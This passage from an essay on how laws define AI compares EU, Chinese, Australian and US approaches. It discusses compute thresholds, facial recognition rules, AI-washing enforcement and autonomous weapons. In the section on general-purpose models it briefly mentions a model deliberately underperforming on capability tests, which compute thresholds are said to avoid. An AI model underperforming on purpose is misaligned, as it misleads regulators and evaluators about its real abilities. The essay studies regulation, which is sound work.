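Weitzel objects that the EU definition covers nearly all software. Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a computer-generated world, runs on a machine, calculates its world with some autonomy and generates new content from a model. It does not adapt, but the definition doesn't require it to. Microsoft Word also corrects spelling automatically and predicts the end of a sentence as the user types.

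The exclusions cover Minecraft fairly well. If its programmers wrote the rules that generate the landscape, the game executes rules defined by people. Word supports Weitzel's point better. Much of it is ordinary data processing, but its text prediction relies on statistical language models, and the Commission gives language models that predict the next word or word fragment as an example of AI.

Weitzel anticipates an appeal to the preamble, and replies that all computation consists of calculating formulas, so an exemption for software that "merely" calculates cannot separate AI from other software. However, the exemption he quotes does not appear in recital 12 as adopted, which distinguishes systems by who defined their rules. His reply does not affect that distinction, because no person chose the millions of numbers in a neural network, even though the network performs simple arithmetic.

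The Commission also answers that "the vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The Act's main duties apply only to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and some systems that must be transparent to users. Weitzel concedes that an overbroad definition is unlikely to matter much unless a high-risk system is involved. He worries more about the word "system", because modern programs use libraries and online services that other people maintain. If one part is high-risk, it is hard to say how far the duties extend.

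The Commission's answer is slightly too strong. Under Article 4, organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally must support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the level of risk. If Word is an AI system, an office that uses it has this duty. The duty is light, particularly since the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and specified that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

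The same amendments left the definition of an AI system unchanged, as a marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but they changed the Act's reach in other ways. The European Parliament reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The EU also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the old wording risked extending the high-risk category too far, and AI that serves only convenience or performance should not count.

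Software that stops a driverless tractor when a child is in its path would be a safety component. Software that only spaces the seeds more evenly could equally be an AI system, but it would not be a safety component unless its failure could endanger people or property. Even for the software that stops the tractor, most of the high-risk duties would apply to the manufacturer only through the EU's separate rules on farm vehicles. The definition of AI is therefore only the first of several questions for a tractor maker, and probably not the most difficult.

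### Where generality returns

The Act does require breadth in its rules for models such as those behind chatbots. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This is close to Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments", and the word "competently" restores ability as a criterion. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

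Like Lea's proposal, this definition needs a practical test. Under the test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (basic arithmetic steps) and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

A higher threshold applies to models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties to assess and reduce dangers. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower figure. Running 10,000 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each would pass the threshold in about 29 days. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

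This avoids two problems with the Legg–Hutter score. A developer can estimate the number of operations from its hardware and training time, and deliberate underperformance on a test does not lower that number. But computation is only a rough guide to ability. Weitzel notes that training costs fell by over 90% between January 2024 and January 2025, and that developers had begun to improve results by using more computation after training, when a model answers a question. A capable new model could therefore stay below the threshold while a weaker, less efficient one exceeds it.

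The Act allows for both errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that it does not present one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also change the threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year.

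The classification now has serious consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Australia

Australia, where Lea lived in 2015, has moved more slowly. Weitzel's collection of definitions includes one from *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a government discussion paper from June 2023 that has no legal force. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws instead of a general AI act, which would have been the obvious place for a statutory definition.

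The discussion paper describes AI as an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as content, forecasts or decisions "without explicit programming". It also refers to human-defined objectives, the phrase the OECD removed five months later. Of all these definitions, this one comes closest to the distinction Lea wanted to draw for consumers between AI and "just another programmable box". It would probably exclude the early medical expert systems that the Commission counts as AI, since people wrote their rules by hand.

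## Can law regulate AI without defining it?

Much of the law that applies to AI does not mention it. A company that lies about using AI breaks the ordinary rules against deception, and a careless manufacturer can be liable in negligence whether or not its product uses AI. A legislature needs a definition when it wants to impose a new duty that covers only some systems, but the term it defines can be much narrower than AI.

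### Six requirements

Schuett argues that a law should use the term AI to set its scope only if the term can be defined well enough, and he proposes six requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise. It must also be understandable, so that people without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle. It should be practicable, meaning that a court can apply it with little effort and the information it usually has, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. The last two requirements are only good legislative practice, so a court would have no obvious ground for striking down a law that failed them.

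Lea finds that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements. He calls it debatable whether they are understandable and practicable, and thinks they clearly meet only the flexibility requirement, since some are decades old and still usable. He admits that these verdicts are subjective. They are also rather coarse, because he judges a dozen definitions together. For example, the European Commission's 2021 draft, with its list of techniques, was surely more precise than Marvin Minsky's 1969 phrase about things that "would require intelligence if done by men".

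Another problem with the first verdict is that whether a definition is over-inclusive depends on the law's objective, and a definition of AI has no objective until somebody attaches a duty to it. Wording that covers every game-playing program would be too broad for a licensing law but harmless in a law that only funds research.

Schuett comes close to this point when he calls the term AI in the 2021 draft an "empty shell". The draft's lists of techniques and high-risk uses largely determined what it regulated. The EU later dropped the list of techniques, so the term matters more now than when he wrote.

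He also considers the objection that courts deal with vague words all the time. He replies that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is an extremely vague term, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. The last point is weaker than it looks, because classifying one real product, as a judge does, is easier than foreseeing all of them. Schuett acknowledges that his preference may come from his legal tradition, since lawyers from civil law countries tend to favour statutory definitions, while common law lawyers are more used to definitions that courts develop.

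### Facial recognition by the police

His alternative is to start from the risk and define whatever causes it. That may be a technique, a use or a capability. He judges each of these by the same six requirements:

| Requirement | The term AI | Techniques | Uses | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
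| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

The narrower terms do better overall, but every column fails the second requirement because a risk rarely has a single cause. Capabilities are also too broad by themselves. For example, vending machines and industrial robots can both move physical objects, but only the robots are likely to injure anyone seriously.

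Schuett therefore recommends combining the elements. His example is a regulation that applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Suppose a city adopts it because such software makes more mistakes with some groups of people, which could lead the police to arrest the wrong person. This rule is better than one about "AI" because it covers a program that learned from labelled photographs and that detectives use to identify suspects, but not a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face.

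But the police could buy a program whose developers trained it without labels, and Schuett warns that unsupervised learning can also reproduce the biases in its data. The reference to supervised learning therefore creates a loophole, and it's hard to see what the city gains from it. A rule against police facial recognition of any kind, like the bans he cites from San Francisco and Boston, avoids the loophole.

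"Facial recognition" needs a definition as well. He suggests one from a group of European data protection authorities, who define it as the automatic processing of digital images "which contain the faces of individuals" to identify, verify or categorise those individuals. Read literally, this covers a program that identifies marathon runners by the numbers on their shirts if their faces are also in the picture. A drafter could fix this by adding "by their facial features".

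### Verbs and nouns

The law professors Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further and doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. One of their examples is a Californian law on social media bots, which defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". Casey and Lemley warn that this definition is so broad that the phone in your pocket might make you a bot. For example, it might cover a runner whose account contains only running times that a phone app posts automatically. The runner would not be breaking the law, though, because it only forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

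This fits Casey and Lemley's main recommendation, which is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". In a passage that Schuett quotes, they say that the law needs rules against unsafe driving, not a rule for deciding whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot. Where a law has to distinguish robots from other things, they want courts to do it case by case, guided by six functional criteria. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want it to be short-lived and drafted by regulators instead of legislators.

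The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already contains a rule of this kind. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Unlike the AI Act, this rule gives a rejected credit applicant the same right whether the scoring program learned its weights or someone chose the same weights by hand, as long as no human takes part in the decision.

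Verbs need interpreting too. A German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Rules about behaviour work less well when the law has to act before anything has gone wrong. Lea wanted a process for certifying machines, and a tractor manufacturer can't work out from a rule against careless sowing whether it needs a certificate. A legislature could require one for every tractor that moves without a driver, but it would then be defining a type of machine, though not "AI". Deciding case by case also works poorly in criminal law, because a developer who could go to prison for building a system needs to know beforehand which systems are illegal.

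Laws that don't mention AI carry risks too. Casey and Lemley point out that the US federal safety standards for motor vehicles assume that only humans drive, and may exclude driverless cars even if they drive better than humans. The assumption restricts driverless cars without anyone having weighed their dangers.

### One hundred policies

Weitzel starts from much the same premise as Lea, writing that we cannot regulate a technology "if we cannot say what it is". His survey does not fit this premise well, because 32 of the 100 policies he collected from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies do not define AI.

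Of the others, 36 refer to some human attribute, usually intelligence, a practice Lea had complained about in 2015. Weitzel objects that such wording misses powerful programs that don't seem human and covers weak ones that do. His example of a weak one is ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that looked for keywords in what people typed and gave stock replies. Its script filled a page and a half, but it convinced many users that it was intelligent.

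The figure of 32 is weaker evidence against Lea than it seems. The 32 include the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul Declaration of 2024, in which governments set out shared aims on AI safety, and national strategies such as Spain's. These texts impose no duties on companies, so no company needs to know whether they apply to it. In a policy paper that Weitzel reproduces, the British government similarly said it did not need "rigid legal definitions" because it was not creating blanket new rules for specific technologies.

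As examples of binding laws without a definition, Weitzel names only those of China and Taiwan. Taiwan doesn't belong there, since his own appendix quotes a definition from its Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence. China is a better example, but its drafters defined other terms instead:

- The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) define "deep synthesis technology" as the use of techniques such as deep learning and virtual reality to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Six groups of examples follow, including face swapping and text-to-speech.
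- The rules on recommendation algorithms, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated into English, list five types of algorithm. Among them are those that rank items, filter searches and dispatch work.
- The 2023 measures on generative AI define "generative AI technology" as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video.

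China has regulated AI for several years without a general definition of it, though it has used some more specific definitions. Lea's claim that regulation cannot work without a general definition is therefore mistaken.

In the rules on algorithms, other terms may be harder to apply than those for the technology. A provider has ten working days to register a service that has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", but the rules define neither phrase. A company that runs a recipe app with a comment section will know that an algorithm ranks its recipes, but the rules don't make clear whether the comments oblige it to register.

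Weitzel concludes that no single definition is likely to suit every field, and advises legislators to choose whether to err towards covering too much or too little. He recommends that a rule on telemarketing be specific and err towards covering too little, because a few unwanted calls do less harm than thousands of dollars in compliance costs for every developer of a mobile app. He recommends the opposite for autonomous weapons. Lea similarly allowed that the law might need several definitions.

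### False claims about AI

Truthful advertising was one of Lea's two examples of areas where the law needs a definition. US regulators have managed without one so far. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. The SEC (2024) found that the firms had told clients they were using AI in certain ways "when, in fact, they were not". The charges included violations of two sections of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 (Mayer Brown, *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”*, 2024), which is older than the term "artificial intelligence".

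The SEC did not have to decide whether a borderline product counted as AI. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2024), both advisers had allegedly failed to develop the algorithm they promised and had not used one to give advice. More recent cases involve cruder fraud. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, describes a suit against two shell entities that allegedly posed as advisers from well-known firms and took $12.5 million from investors. Their AI trading signals did not exist. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports losses of more than $15 million from fake AI trading schemes.

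The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in general, has also brought cases over whether products perform as advertised. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", partly because the company had never tested whether the service was as good as a human lawyer. That complaint would have been the same if the software had contained no AI.

Lea's own case is harder: a vacuum cleaner is sold as "AI" but finds its way around a room by rules that a programmer wrote. Under US deception law, the regulator would ask what a reasonable buyer takes the label to mean and whether that matters to the purchase, and might commission a survey to find out. If most buyers expect the machine to learn the layout of their home and it doesn't, the label is misleading, whatever engineers or the OECD mean by the term. If buyers have no clear expectation, the regulator will probably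 lose, and a statutory definition would help. But the definition could also help the seller, who might add a trivial machine-learning component and then point out that the product is legally AI.

A definition matters more when companies have a duty to disclose their use of AI. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement is looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. A company doesn't need an exact definition to avoid lying about AI, but it has to decide what counts as AI before it can list all its uses. In December 2025, an advisory committee recommended that the SEC require companies to state their own definitions of AI. The SEC then wouldn't have to choose one, but investors might find it hard to compare companies that define AI differently. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger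 Action* notes that neither the committee's proposal nor earlier staff guidance was a Commission rule.

### Autonomous weapons

Lea's other example was automated weapons, which the laws of war already cover. An army must distinguish between soldiers and civilians whether a person, a timer or a neural network sets off the weapon. Governments need a definition if they want a new rule, such as a ban or a requirement for human control.

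Countries have discussed rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draw up the elements of an agreement by 2026. A draft that the group's chair circulated in 2025 characterises an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human user intervening in those tasks. The US Department of Defense has used a similar definition since 2012, and neither text requires the weapon to use AI.

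The results differ from those of a definition based on AI. A gun turret that fires at anything that moves would count, even if it used only a motion sensor, but a machine-learning program that lists targets for an officer to approve would not, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on each name. Including the turret is right if the aim is to stop machines from killing without a human decision. Whether to exclude the program depends on how far the officer's approval counts as a human decision, and a definition of AI would not help to settle that.

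Weitzel prefers broad wording for weapons because he thinks the largest risk is that developers will design around a narrow rule. A manufacturer could, for instance, add a button for a soldier to press before each shot. But he does not discuss how broad wording could make an arms control agreement harder to reach. The UN experts work by consensus, so a government could block a text that covered the automatic missile defences on its own ships. His advice suits a national legislature better, since a weapons manufacturer cannot veto a statute.

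### The narrower terms

Lea could fairly reply that all of these alternatives still depend on definitions. A law that avoids the term "AI" has to define facial recognition, autonomous weapons or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Some narrower terms are hardly easier to define than AI. Schuett suggests defining recursive self-improvement as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That would include a chess program that gets better by playing against itself, and probably a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections. Representative Casar's planned ban on recursive self-improvement would need a narrower definition.

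The reply is correct, but defining facial recognition is easier than defining AI, the task Lea set. Anyone who knows that a rule is about faces can see that it should not cover the numbers on runners' shirts, and can correct the wording. Someone drafting a general definition of AI has no such purpose to check it against. A mistake in defining facial recognition also affects only the rules on facial recognition.

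On the other hand, narrow laws cover only the dangers that somebody has already thought of. A ban on police facial recognition does not apply to a system that identifies people by the way they walk, so the legislature would have to pass another law to cover it. Lea's case for a general definition is most persuasive here. If a country sets up a body to investigate new risks from AI, like the expert committees Lea wanted, the statute has to describe the body's field of work broadly enough to include systems that don't exist yet. Over-inclusive wording would do little harm there if it only allowed the body to investigate.
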